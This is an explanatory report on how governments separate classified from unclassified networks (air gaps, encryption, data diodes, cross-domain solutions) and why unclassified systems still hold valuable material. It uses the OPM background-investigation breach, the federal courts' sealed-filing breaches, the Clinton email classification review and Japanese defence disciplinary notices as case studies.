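# Air gaps, network separation and the value of unclassified government networks to state attackers

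## How governments separate classified from unclassified computers

A computer or network has an air gap when it has no network connection to the outside world. Governments keep classified information off the internet with air gaps and with several looser arrangements that are often called air gaps too. Most government work involves nothing classified, and officials do it on ordinary connected networks with email, web browsing and links to suppliers. Security staff call the classified network the high side and the unclassified (or less classified) network the low side.

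The arrangement protects secrets only if the material that would do harm in foreign hands is on the classified side and an attacker on the unclassified side has no way to reach it. State hackers have been testing both conditions since at least the 1990s, with mixed results. Companies that build advanced AI now face a related problem with model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, but researchers and products need them every day.

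### Classification as a forecast of harm

President Barack Obama set the current US classification rules in Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (White House, 2009). The order is still in force, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), a statement from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government.

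An authorised official can classify information only if they judge that its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe that damage. The level depends on how severe the expected damage is: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The information must also concern one of eight subjects, including military plans, intelligence sources, foreign relations and weak points in infrastructure. Most people who mark documents rely on earlier judgements, either carrying over the markings of the documents they draw on or following a guide that a senior official has approved.

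Under the same order, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who hesitates between two levels must pick the lower. There are decent reasons for these rules, since secrecy is expensive and officials tend to use it to hide mistakes, which the order forbids. But the rules also put borderline material on lower-security networks by design. Plenty of other material that a foreign intelligence service would pay for, such as one office's phone list, is not even borderline, because nobody can describe how its loss would damage national security.

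### Three American networks

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs long-distance communications for the US Department of Defense, also now called the Department of War. DISA's 2012 page *Network Services* describes a single worldwide network, "partitioned by security demands", with separate data services for each class of information.

NIPRNet is the unclassified service. DISA's 2009 fact sheet *Network Services (NS)* gives its full name as the "Unclassified but Sensitive" Internet Protocol Router Network and lists internet access among the services it provides. By 2010 the network had grown faster than the department could monitor. The department spent $10 million that year mapping it, partly to find users it suspected had joined without permission.

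SIPRNet carries information classified up to Secret. Its users can send email, view web pages and transfer files much as they would on the internet. DISA's *Secret IP* describes it as the Defense Department's largest command-and-control data network. The State Department also uses it, and Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand have some access.

The Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS) is for Top Secret material and "sensitive compartmented information", which is intelligence that people need a specific further approval to see. It was originally designed for the intelligence agencies, according to the Department of War's 2019 story *Intelligence Communications System Gets Tech Refresh*. The trade publication MeriTalk reports that JWICS began in the 1990s with video conferences between the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Pentagon and now has hundreds of thousands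 of users.

The high side is a set of large working networks, and somebody who gets inside one of them may find a great deal within reach. Protection has also varied between agencies. In June 2026 President Donald Trump re-established the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) and gave it power to issue binding security directives to the owners of every national security system. One stated aim in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America’s Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) is to give civilian agencies' sensitive systems the same level of defence as the military's, which suggests that some of them lacked it.

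### What "air-gapped" can mean

CISA (2020), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, defines an air gap strictly, as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and any logical connection between them is not automated. Two systems still meet that definition if a clerk copies a file from one onto a disc and carries it to the other. One account from 2001 describes intelligence workers with as many as six computers on a desk, one for each kind of information.

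SIPRNet is not air-gapped in the strict sense. Its traffic crosses long-distance lines that the department shares among several services, which are kept separate by encryption. An encryption device sits between each classified local network and the shared line (DISA requires customers to bring their own). The device encrypts each outgoing packet and gives it a new address, so the shared equipment handles only encrypted data. It discards any incoming traffic that did not come from a partner device with the right key. If the devices and keys are sound, an outsider on the shared line can neither read the traffic nor inject any. However, SIPRNet is still physically connected to equipment that other services use, and it also has official gateways to other federal agencies, the intelligence community and allies.

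Logical segmentation divides one physical network into parts and uses firewalls and switch settings to control the traffic between them. It is weaker than an air gap, which is the extreme case of segmentation, because an administrator can undo the configuration by mistake in a minute.

A data diode is hardware that lets data flow in one direction only. The glossary of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which uses the term *one-way transfer device*, gives a fibre-optic isolator as the usual example. Such a device might have a light source at one end of a fibre, a sensor at the other, and nothing to carry light back. Computers normally acknowledge the data they receive, but they can't do so across a diode, so the sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting code without confirmation that it arrived. An organisation that needs traffic both ways must build two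 separate paths, according to the security manual of New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB.

The last arrangement, a cross-domain solution, is an approved device or program that checks and passes data between networks of different classification. A document moving from a Secret network to an unclassified one might go through filters that accept only certain file types, remove hidden data and search for classification markings, and then to a human reviewer who approves or refuses it. Some cross-domain products move no files and only let a person view several networks from one screen. An office within the National Security Agency evaluates these products for US government use.

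When people call a large government network "air-gapped", they often mean that it is separated by encryption and has a few guarded gateways. Official usage is also loose. In the same NIST glossary, the entry for *logical perimeter* gives "air gap" as the common name for the place where a person with authority reviews what leaves a system. The trade press uses the term even more broadly. TechTarget's *air gapping* includes machines that may share a rack with connected ones, and separation that is purely logical. A claim that an attacker "jumped an air gap" therefore means little without knowing how the network was separated.

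### Two rules, and the work that strains them

In 1973 David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, who worked on Air Force problems at the research corporation MITRE, expressed the logic of such a boundary mathematically. In their model, every running program and file has a label consisting of a level (unclassified < Confidential < Secret < Top Secret) and a set of compartments. One label dominates another if its level is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. P denotes the program's label and F the file's.

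- The program may read the file only if P dominates F. This is "no reading up".
- The program may write to the file only if F dominates P. This is "no writing down".

The reason for the first rule is obvious, but the second exists mainly because of software. The Air Force could trust a cleared officer not to paste a Secret paragraph into an unclassified memo, but it could not be sure of every program she ran, and a program with hidden code could copy the paragraph without her knowledge. If both rules hold, information can only stay at the same classification level or move to a higher one.

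Offices have to move some data up to classified networks. Security updates start on a vendor's website, and field reports often start on an ordinary laptop. The rules permit both transfers, because receiving data doesn't reveal any secrets. But the rules cover only secrecy, so a virus can travel up inside an update without breaking either of them. A few years later Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, published mirror-image rules against contamination, which let data flow only from more trusted systems to less trusted ones. If systems were ranked the same way for secrecy and for trust, obeying both sets of rules would stop all data from passing between levels. In practice someone on the classified side checks updates and installs them by hand, often late, which leaves old flaws open to any intruder who gets in.

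Orders and briefings have to move to systems with a lower classification, which breaks the second rule. A Secret plan to move a battalion, for example, eventually requires somebody to book buses on an unclassified system. Bell and LaPadula allowed for this with "trusted" programs, which are exempt from the second rule because somebody has verified their behaviour. Cross-domain solutions developed from that idea. More often, a person reads the classified document and types a cleaned-up version on the lower system. The 2009 White House order encourages this. When only a small portion of a document is classified, it directs officials to put that portion in a separate addendum where they can, or else to prepare a version that can circulate at the lowest possible level. Each transfer depends on somebody correctly judging what the remaining text reveals.

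### What a remote thief needs

To steal data from an isolated network, an attacker in another country needs a way to get the first malicious program in, a way to send it commands, and a way to get the data out (exfiltration). On a connected network, one deceptive email can deliver the program, and ordinary web traffic then carries the commands and the stolen data. Each form of separation removes only some of these routes.

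| Separation | Way in | Way to send commands | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air gap | A USB drive, a new device or an insider | Files on the next drive that someone carries in | A drive that someone carries back |
| Encryption over shared lines | A computer on the protected side, or a gateway | Through a gateway | Through a gateway |
| Logical segmentation | A wrong setting, or an administrator's account that works in both parts | The same opening | The same opening |
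| Diode from low to high | A malicious file in the permitted flow | Later files in the same flow | None through the diode |
| Cross-domain solution | A file that passes the filters | Instructions hidden in approved files | Data disguised as approved traffic |

The air gap makes all three slow and uncertain, but not impossible. A hacker on a connected network can type a command, look at the result and try something else within seconds. If the commands travel on USB drives, each exchange has to wait until an employee plugs the right drive into the right machine, so the attacker has to guess in advance what the malware will find and program its responses. That takes money and patience, which mostly restricts such attacks to states.

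Not every attacker needs a way in, a way to send commands and a way to get data out. Malware meant to wreck equipment rather than steal data needs only a way in. An insider, a person who misuses authorised access, is already in and gives commands in person, so needs only a way to get data out. University researchers have shown that malware can leak data from an isolated computer by radio, sound or heat to a nearby receiver. These techniques may provide a way to send commands or get data out, but the attacker must first get the malware onto the machine and a receiver close to it.

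### Sensitive information on the low side

Separation doesn't stop an attacker who can find what he wants on the unclassified network. One reason it may be there is spillage, the official term for classified information ending up on a system not approved to hold it. If an employee pastes a Secret paragraph into an ordinary email to thirty people, copies end up on a mail server, thirty laptops, some phones and the backups, and an attacker already in the mail server can read it. Under the CNSS instruction on spillage, staff who see evidence of a possible spill must immediately notify the owner of the information, two security managers and the responsible incident response centre, and then begin a preliminary inquiry. The paragraph remains legally Secret, because under the 2009 order unauthorised disclosure does not declassify information.

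A second kind of material, controlled unclassified information, is kept on unclassified networks on purpose. This is the US label for information that is not classified but that law or policy requires the government to protect. Obama created it in 2010 to replace inconsistent agency labels such as "For Official Use Only". It covers things like tax records, export-controlled engineering data and law enforcement files, and much of it is on internet-connected networks, including those of private contractors. Officials now treat spills of this information more seriously than they once did. The 2015 definitions in NIST's *spillage* cover only classified data, while the 2022 definition in NIST's *contamination* also covers controlled unclassified information.

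The hardest case is aggregation, in which many harmless items reveal something sensitive when combined. Suppose a military transport squadron is going abroad in secret. Its supply office uses an unclassified purchasing system to order engine filters for dusty conditions and three months' worth of tyres, for delivery by 1 March. The travel office books eleven mechanics on commercial flights to Muscat on 4 March, with open returns. The duty roster, a spreadsheet on a shared drive, lists 62 people as unavailable from 6 March to 4 June.

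Each record could be routine on its own, since squadrons restock, mechanics go on courses, and people come off rosters for exercises and leave. But the mechanics' names appear in both the bookings and the roster, and the squadron's account number is on the parts order. Anyone who uses those details to link the three records learns the unit, the destination, the arrival date, the number of people and the length of the stay, which is roughly what the deployment order contains.

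Under the 2009 order, US officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and if that association or relationship meets the ordinary standard for classification. A one-page summary of the squadron's plans would very likely qualify, as information about military operations. But in this example nobody in the government writes that summary. Three offices each hold one record, correctly left unmarked, and only the thief combines them.

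An attacker who infers plans from unclassified records may get them wrong. The systems hold thousands of irrelevant orders and bookings, plans change, and a careful planner can add misleading records. Finding the few records that belong together takes bulk theft and a fair amount of analysis. The government could stop the attacker by moving purchasing, travel and rosters onto SIPRNet, but suppliers and airlines need the dates and are not connected to that network.

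## Records about people: the US personnel office and the federal courts

Before a government gives people access to secrets, it has to ask them many intrusive questions, at a time when they can't yet use a classified computer. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's central personnel agency, handled most of these background checks and kept the answers on an unclassified network. In 2014 hackers copied the investigation records of about 21.5 million people from that network. The federal courts had a similar problem with documents that judges had sealed. Unlike OPM, the courts tried moving the most sensitive ones onto isolated computers, so their experience gives some idea of how much isolation helps.

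### What a background investigation collects

People who need a security clearance fill in Standard Form 86, which asks about mental illness, drug and alcohol use, past arrests and bankruptcies. Applicants must list relatives and contacts, including foreign ones. They must also give their Social Security number, which Americans use for tax and much of their financial business, and that of any partner who lives with them. Investigators then check the answers and write reports on what they find. The hackers also took these reports, which experts thought were perhaps the most damaging part of the stolen data, according to the radio station WUNC (2015).

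A single completed form would be hard to classify. It describes a private citizen's life, and an official would struggle to say how disclosing one person's overdraft would harm national security. OPM also collected the forms over the internet, where applicants entered their details in a system called e-QIP. OPM shut e-QIP down after the theft came to light, according to eWeek's *OPM Admits Breach Had Wider Reach*. Contractors who worked on the investigations had logins to OPM's network, and agencies across the government needed the results.

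OPM could have run the network better. An official from its inspector general's office told Congress that the agency did not keep track of all its servers and databases, according to The Washington Times (2015). Much of the equipment was also old. At a hearing of the House Oversight Committee (2015), its chairman, Jason Chaffetz, said that OPM had spent $577 million on computing since 2008, roughly 80 percent of it on legacy systems.

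### From a contractor's password to the mainframe

The earliest trace of hackers on OPM's network dates from July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events* (2016). OPM learned of an intrusion only in March 2014, when an outside party noticed data leaving. Its staff chose to watch the hackers for some weeks before removing them, and in that time the hackers copied manuals and other technical documents. One witness told the committee that such documents might contain account names, machine names and network addresses for important systems.

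On 7 May, while OPM was still watching the hackers it knew about, someone logged in with a background-investigation contractor's credentials and set up a hidden way back in. On 27 May OPM expelled the known hackers but missed the one using the contractor's login. In June that intruder opened a remote desktop session, which lets a person operate one computer from another, and reached servers that supported the investigations. By 23 June the intruder was in the mainframe that held the investigation files, according to Dark Reading's *OPM Breach Two Waves of Attacks Likely Connected, Congressional Probe Concludes*.

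The attackers got from login to mainframe in less than seven weeks. At the time, 99 percent of users needed only a password to get onto OPM's networks, according to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016). Chaffetz said of the general attitude in federal systems, "Once you get on the other side of the wall, they just believe you."

The intruder copied investigation files from 3 July into August, according to an official timeline described in FCW's *The OPM breach details you haven't seen* (2015). In October the intruder moved into an Interior Department data centre that hosted OPM's personnel records, and in December took 4.2 million of them. The intruder took the fingerprint data on or around 26 March 2015. About three weeks later, a contractor on OPM's security team noticed suspicious traffic to opmsecurity.org, a web address registered under the name Steve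 Rogers, Captain America's alter ego.

The House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a report by the Republican majority's staff, gives both the 4.2 million and 21.5 million figures. About 1.8 million of the 21.5 million people had never applied for a background investigation, and most of these were applicants' spouses or partners. OPM put the fingerprint count at about 1.1 million in July 2015, in an announcement reprinted as the 446th Airlift Wing's *OPM announces steps to protect workers from cyber threats*, but the House investigators later put it at 5.6 million. The full loss may be larger. A committee staffer told Nextgov that the government will probably never know what the hackers touched for about 17 months after July 2012, because OPM kept so few network logs.

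The House report linked the thefts to two hacker groups, Axiom and Deep Panda, that security companies had tied to China, but it did not name a country. Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, would not support the report, partly because he thought it was too lenient on contractors. The intruder had used a contractor's credentials to get in, and Cummings considered the government's security requirements for contractors inadequate.

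### What a foreign intelligence service could do with the files

Suppose an intelligence officer wants to recruit an American who works on submarines and is short of money. With the OPM files loaded into a database, she can search for shipyard engineers who hold a clearance, have been through a bankruptcy and have a relative in her own country. The search might return a dozen names, each with an address, a list of friends and an investigator's notes. Lawfare quoted a commentator who listed gambling habits, unpaid bills and affairs among the things such an officer would now know.

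The files could also expose officers working under cover. WUNC reported that a foreign government that has collected Social Security numbers from American visa applicants can look for the same numbers in the stolen records. A missing file can also be a clue. If an embassy lists a woman as a State Department economist, and everyone else in her section has an investigation file at OPM but she does not, an intelligence agency may have investigated her and kept the file to itself. The gap might also come from a misspelt name or a damaged record, so a careful service would treat it as a reason to put her under surveillance.

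Stolen fingerprints are a longer-lasting problem because an officer who travels under a new name still has the same prints. The Congressional Research Service warned that prints of high enough quality could be used for criminal or counterintelligence purposes, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *What Federal Employees Really Need To Worry About After the Chinese Hack*. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, expected the files to stay useful to China until the people in them "age off", according to *Cyber Aware Case Study*, a training document from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

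The consequences on public record, as opposed to the possible ones, are mostly expense and disruption. OPM signed a $20 million contract for credit monitoring and identity-theft services for the 4.2 million people in the personnel files. The Defense Department then arranged cover for the other 21.5 million through a government-wide purchasing arrangement worth an estimated $500 million, and did not finish its first round of notifications until December 2015. Congress later required ten years of protection for the people affected.

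Evidence that the stolen records were used for espionage is weaker. OPM said in July 2015 that it had no information suggesting misuse, but that was only a few months after the discovery, and a competent intelligence service would try to leave no trace. The most specific claim came from two unnamed US officials in a Los Angeles Times report, relayed by Truthdig's *China and Russia Are Cross-Indexing Hacked Data to Identify U.S. Spies*. They said that foreign services had compromised at least one clandestine network of American engineers and scientists who gave technical help to undercover operatives. However, they attributed this to several stolen collections used together, including airline records and medical insurance forms as well as clearance applications. Outsiders cannot tell how much the OPM files contributed.

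Some analysts thought the fears went too far. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations called blackmail an overstated threat. It also argued that the files would add little to spearphishing (deceptive emails tailored to one recipient), which already works well with what people post on LinkedIn and Facebook. The spearphishing argument is convincing, but it applies only where attackers can easily get similar information elsewhere. Investigators' notes are not posted on social media, and a near-complete list of clearance holders is not available anywhere else, so the argument does much less to ease the worry about officers under cover.

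### Whether classifying the database would have helped

Officials could probably have classified the whole OPM database as a compilation, even though OPM could not have classified most of the forms individually, because the database identified almost everyone with a security clearance and recorded their debts and foreign relatives.

Keeping the records on a classified network would have made them hard to use. Applicants have no clearance yet, so they could not have filled in the form there. Every contractor and agency official who needed to look up a file, even at agencies that do hardly any classified work, would have needed a clearance and a terminal in an approved room. A network with that many users would have been expensive, and each user would have been a possible insider threat.

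A split design seems more workable. Applicants would still use a website, but OPM would move each finished case to an isolated archive, perhaps through a data diode, and bring a file back only when somebody reopened the case. The archive would not need thousands of users, though investigators would wait longer for old files. This design would have made the theft far smaller, since the 21.5 million people affected cannot all have been under investigation in the summer of 2014. An intruder with a contractor's login would have found little beyond the current caseload. That would still have been a serious loss, because current cases contain the most recent information and include the people about to receive access.

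Ordinary security might have achieved a good deal for less money. House investigators concluded that OPM could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the theft by requiring an identity card as well as a password as soon as it knew what the hackers were after. They made that judgement in hindsight, and a patient group that was already inside and held the network's manuals might well have found another way. The government's remedy was to have the Defense Department design, build and operate the systems for a new National Background Investigations Bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Could the federal government’s cybersecurity woes be solved*.

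### The courts' category of highly sensitive documents

The federal courts manage their cases in a system called Case Management/Electronic Case Files (CM/ECF). Lawyers upload filings to it, judges and clerks work from it, and the public can buy copies of most documents through a linked website called PACER. Judges seal some filings to keep them from the public, for instance to protect an informant or an ongoing investigation. Clerks kept sealed filings in the same system as other filings but restricted who could open them.

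On 6 January 2021, the judiciary disclosed an "apparent compromise" of CM/ECF, its electronic case-filing system (U.S. Courts, *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach*, 2021). It had begun checking its systems a few weeks earlier, after the discovery that hackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds Orion, a network-monitoring product that the courts and many agencies used. The US government blamed Russia for that operation.

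Courts have no authority to classify information (Leiserson 2025, *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)*), so they created their own category, the highly sensitive document. Lawyers had to deliver these documents on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and court staff kept them off CM/ECF. According to the 2021 annual report of the U.S. Courts, the judiciary's central office gave courts technical guidance for building stand-alone systems "not connected to any network". Such systems are more strictly separated than SIPRNet.

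The category was narrow on purpose. Examples of what belonged in it included wiretap applications and national security matters, according to Bloomberg Law's *Corporate Secrets at Risk in Hack of U.S. Courts Documents*. The judiciary expected most filings of several other kinds to remain sealed on CM/ECF, including:

- presentence reports, which describe a convicted person's history and circumstances for the judge
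- pretrial release reports
- pleadings about a defendant's cooperation, in most criminal cases
- administrative immigration records and many sealed civil filings

The third item, cooperation pleadings, is surprising because these documents can reveal that a defendant is helping prosecutors, often against people who would want to know. The judiciary admitted that the new procedure was a burden, and it probably left these documents where they were because there are so many of them. It also let each court decide which documents the procedure covered. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* (2025) reported that courts ended up with different definitions.

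### What the hackers found on the connected system

In August 2025 Politico reported another breach of CM/ECF. The judiciary then acknowledged "recent escalated cyberattacks of a sophisticated and persistent nature" in *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (U.S. Courts, 2025). The judiciary did not say who was responsible or what they took, so nearly everything known about the breach comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters.

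According to an investigation report that Bloomberg News read in part for *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025), the hackers had been inside the courts' system for years and had searched specifically for sealed records. They got in with stolen credentials and a flaw in an outdated server. One source told Bloomberg Law that the weaknesses were related to those in the 2020 intrusion, disclosed in January 2021. If so, the courts had moved their most sensitive documents off the system without fully fixing the weaknesses that had exposed them.

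The targets included sealed documents in espionage, fraud, money-laundering and foreign-agent cases in at least three regional federal court circuits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025). The New York Times' *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (2025) reported that some searches covered mid-level criminal cases, including some involving people with Russian and Eastern European surnames. The breach also revealed the identities of cooperating witnesses and victims, according to *Cyberattacks on U.S. Courts System Affect White-Collar Criminal Clients* (Black, Campisi and Aquino, 2025). None of these reports identifies a witness who came to harm.

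Two people told Bloomberg News that investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The New York Times' sources held Russia at least partly responsible, but it was unclear whether an arm of Russian intelligence was behind the intrusion or whether other countries had taken part. Two of Bloomberg Law's sources said investigators did not think drug cartels were behind it, although cartels would also have had an obvious interest in informants' names.

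There is some evidence that separation worked. CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System*, citing Politico, reports that the courts kept details of their most highly protected witnesses on a separate system, which the breach did not reach. Leiserson notes that classified national security information was also on other systems. Nobody has reported a theft from the stand-alone computers that courts set up in 2021, as one would expect if the air gap held, but the courts have disclosed so little that this does not prove much.

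Also, some documents in the top category probably never reached those computers. In the summer of 2025 court administrators told judges, clerks and the Justice Department to remove the most sensitive documents from CM/ECF quickly, and a Justice Department memo on the subject cited the department's guidance from early 2021. The instruction suggests that the 2021 rule had not cleared the system of such documents. Some may have been there since before the rule, which changed how lawyers filed new papers. In other cases the local court may have defined "highly sensitive" too narrowly, or a busy lawyer may have uploaded a file as usual.

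The hackers may have altered court records as well as read them. A source told Politico that the breach had led to changes in about a dozen court dockets, the official lists of what has happened in a case. CM/ECF was kept running after 2020 because shutting it down for repairs would have halted everyday court business, while leaving it on seemed to risk only a limited leak. Leiserson considers that choice defensible if the hackers could only steal copies, but much harder to defend if they could change the record.

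### Widening the category

The courts first responded by increasing isolation. In the summer of 2025, more than a dozen district courts changed their filing rules. The Eastern District of Virginia, which hears many national security cases, ordered lawyers to submit all sealed documents on paper. The courts had also begun adding a second login check to CM/ECF in May 2025, more than four years after the first disclosure.

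Paper filing proved hard to sustain. Arkady Bukh, a criminal defence lawyer, told Black and colleagues that filing in person had raised the costs of his practice. Paper filing also reduced public access, because judges often unseal documents later and paper documents do not then appear on PACER. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025) found that some courts replaced the files online with a one-page notice telling readers to contact the court, for which PACER still charged its normal fee. After judges had unsealed material in a number of cases, a reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for it. Half uploaded the right document and the rest did not reply.

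By late September the courts were moving to a compromise in which lawyers could again file sealed documents through CM/ECF but nobody could open them there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). In principle this resembles a data diode, because documents go in and do not come out. The judiciary has not explained how the new system, called Sealed Document Security, works. If it relies on software settings inside the old system, an intruder with an administrator's account might be able to undo it.

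The judiciary's longer-term plan is to replace the system. Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the judiciary said it had brought the replacement forward by two to three years, with six district courts due to start testing parts of it that year. Senator Ron Wyden had also asked for an independent public review of both breaches. The courts' administrative office replied with its modernisation plans and sidestepped the request.

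The main argument for protecting only a narrow category of records is that it causes little enough disruption to last. The 2021 rule left most lawyers' daily work unchanged, whereas the broader paper rules of 2025 began to loosen within weeks. But a narrow category protects only the records officials thought to include, and officials tend to think about the gravest cases. A foreign intelligence service may also want the file of a mid-level fraud defendant with a Russian surname who is talking to prosecutors, and the 2021 rule would probably have left that file on CM/ECF.

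Exposed records can also reveal that isolated ones exist. When the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., adopted the 2021 rule, it kept highly sensitive documents off CM/ECF but noted each filing on the docket there, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Highly Sensitive Documents May Not Be Filed on CM/ECF* (2021). An intruder who could read the docket would not see the document but could still learn that the case had one and when it was filed. Similarly, the embassy economist with no file at OPM stands out because her colleagues have files there.

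## Sensitive material on unclassified email

OPM and the courts decided as institutions where to keep their records, but individual email senders make that choice for each message, often in a hurry. As a result, some classified information ends up in ordinary mailboxes, along with far more mail that nobody would classify but that a foreign government would like to read.

### Thirty thousand messages from one account

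The best public measurement of classified information on unclassified email comes from the FBI's review of Hillary Clinton's messages. Clinton, US secretary of state from January 2009 to February 2013, used a private server instead of a government email account. In December 2014 she gave the State Department about 30,000 work messages, and FBI investigators later read all of them. They sent any message that might contain classified information to the agency that seemed to own the information. That agency decided whether the information was classified when the message was sent and whether it should be classified at the time of the review.

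*Statement by FBI Director James B. Comey* (2016) announced the results in July. Agencies judged that 110 of the messages, in 52 email chains, had contained classified information when sent. Eight chains contained Top Secret information, 36 Secret and eight Confidential. Agencies classified about 2,000 more messages as Confidential only afterwards.

About one in 270 of the 30,000 messages Clinton handed over, or a little over two a month, contained information that was classified at the time. Including information classified later raises the rate to about one in 14. The FBI also recovered several thousand work messages that she had not handed over, and agencies judged that only three of those had been classified when sent. The most sensitive messages therefore don't appear to have been left out of the 30,000, although Comey thought that other work messages were permanently lost.

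The FBI's written report, *Clinton E-Mail Investigation* (2016), gives a higher figure of 81 email chains, 68 of which were still classified. That figure covers everything investigators found on the servers, and the FBI warned in a footnote that it could change as agencies sent more responses.

The State Department finished its own review in 2019. It held 38 current and former officials culpable for 91 violations, according to the Associated Press report *38 people cited for violations in Clinton email probe* (2019). It found another 497 violations for which it could not assign blame, a figure Senator Charles Grassley (2019) repeated in a letter to the department.

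The department's 588 violations outnumber the FBI's 110 messages by more than five to one. Several people can commit violations over one message, which may explain some of the gap. Reviewers had probably also decided that some of the 2,000 later-classified messages had contained classified information when they were sent. They checked for this first, according to a letter to Grassley from the U.S. Department of State (2019).

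*Clinton email probe finds no deliberate mishandling of classified information* (Beech, 2019) reported that none of the emails at issue had been marked as classified. Comey had said that a very small number carried markings, but he may have been counting stray labels on single paragraphs. Either way, few of these officials seem to have copied marked documents from one network to the other. More likely, they typed what they remembered or had just heard. They would not have needed a USB drive or cable to do this, and a filter between the networks would have had nothing to inspect.

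Grassley highlighted the reviewers' finding that some officials had "deliberately transmitted" classified information by unclassified email. The same review found no "persuasive evidence" of systemic, deliberate mishandling, according to Fox News. Both findings can be right if individual officials each decided that one message was worth the risk.

### How far to trust the counts

Clinton's private server was unusual, but the people writing to her probably handled email in the ordinary way. Most of her messages went to or came from colleagues on the department's unclassified system. When an aide sent her something too sensitive for unclassified email, a copy stayed in the aide's account on that system, as it would have whichever address she used. The department's reviewers concluded that the private server "did not necessarily increase the likelihood" of people sending classified information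 on unclassified systems. The server did increase the risk of theft, because it lacked the department's network monitoring.

The rate may not hold for other people or agencies. A secretary of state's mail covers more sensitive subjects than a junior consular officer's. Comey also said that the State Department generally took less care with classified information than other parts of the government, especially on unclassified email.

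The review also came five to nine years after the events, when many of the people involved had left and could not be interviewed, according to a Grassley release that the River Cities' Reader printed as *Protocols to safeguard classified material were violated an additional 497 times* (2019). This is one reason so many violations have not been attributed to a specific person.

A more basic objection is that the counts measure how freely officials classify things. The Foreign Policy Association reproduced a line from Clinton's email that was marked Confidential. It gave the purpose of a phone call, which was to offer condolences on a president's death and congratulate his successor. Disclosing that seems unlikely to damage national security. The State Department told Grassley that a finding might change if reviewers learned that a supposedly classified fact had appeared in a foreign newspaper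 on the day of the email.

The 2,000 later classifications are especially weak evidence of carelessness. State Department officials made them while preparing Clinton's emails for public release, so they were deciding what anyone could read. A foreign minister's frank remark about a neighbouring country may be harmless between two diplomats but damaging in a newspaper. Patrick Kennedy, the department's under secretary for management, told the FBI that unclassified information given in confidence could become classified in such a review.

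Some also complain that the counts are too low. Staff from the intelligence agencies' inspector general told Senate investigators that senior State Department officials had tried to play down how many of the emails were classified, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Grassley. But the intelligence agencies have their own bias, since they tend to protect information they own.

Agencies rated 44 of the chains Secret or Top Secret. Even if they were wrong about half, people at the top of the department were still using unclassified email about once every two months to discuss material that could do serious damage if disclosed.

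### Two notices from Japan

Japan's defence forces announce disciplinary cases in short public notices, which describe the same kind of lapse without the politics. The Ministry of Defense's *防衛省における特定秘密に係る情報保全事案について* (2025) describes several cases involving "specially designated secrets", a legal category with its own vetting and lists of authorised staff.

In one case, at the Defense Intelligence Headquarters in Tokyo, the system that a staff member normally used for these secrets was about to go out of service for replacement. To keep working in the meantime, the staff member twice moved secret data by USB drive to a system not approved for it, knowing that this was forbidden. A colleague was supposed to inspect the data before each transfer but accepted a verbal assurance instead. In February 2025 the staff member used the unapproved system to email a file containing some of the secret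 material, noticed the mistake at once and recalled the message before anyone read it. The ministry cut the sender's pay by a fifth for one month and the colleague's by a thirtieth.

In the other email case, in September 2025, a member of an air force reconnaissance squadron at Misawa accidentally sent a secret document to everyone in the units concerned after failing to check the address line. Twenty people opened it before the sender recalled it. The worst result was that three of them, who had passed the vetting but were not on the list for that secret, saw it. The email was sent on an approved system, so this wasn't spillage in the usual sense.

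The Japan Ground Self-Defense Force's *懲戒処分の公表* (2026) reports a more senior offender, a 41-year-old lieutenant colonel at the army's headquarters who was reprimanded in March 2026 for handling secret data on official computers not approved for it. The defence ministry found no leak to outsiders in the cases it described in 2025. The notices cover only detected incidents, so they do not show how many went undetected.

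### Why people write on the low side

The Japanese staff member broke the rules to get work done while the proper system was unavailable. State Department reviewers gave a similar explanation for some of the Clinton emails, saying officials had sent them "in furtherance of expedience".

Officials put sensitive material on unclassified email partly because it is faster. On the night of the attack on the US mission in Benghazi in September 2012, an adviser to the American ambassador to the United Nations emailed colleagues about the search for Chris Stevens, the missing ambassador to Libya. The adviser marked the message unclassified, and officials later classified part of it. In an emergency, the people who need the news may be at dinner or in a car, where they can read ordinary email on their phones. They can't read a message on the classified network until they get to an approved terminal,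 usually in a room where they have to leave their phones outside.

Travel makes this worse, because a diplomat abroad may be an hour from the nearest such room. Suppose a colleague in Washington sends a negotiator a question while she is on a train. She can return to the embassy and answer fully that evening, or reply now in vague language that she hopes only her colleague will understand. Many people would reply now, and if the colleague doesn't understand, the next message has to be more explicit.

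Officials also use unclassified email to include colleagues without clearances. A minister's visit involves hotel bookers, press officers, outside experts and officials from the host country. If one of them needs to be on an email thread, the whole thread has to be on the unclassified system. It may start with car times and, twenty replies later, include the reason the minister wants to see a particular general alone, without any single reply seeming like a big step. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2015) quotes federal guidance that spills often begin with information that people first thought was less sensitive.

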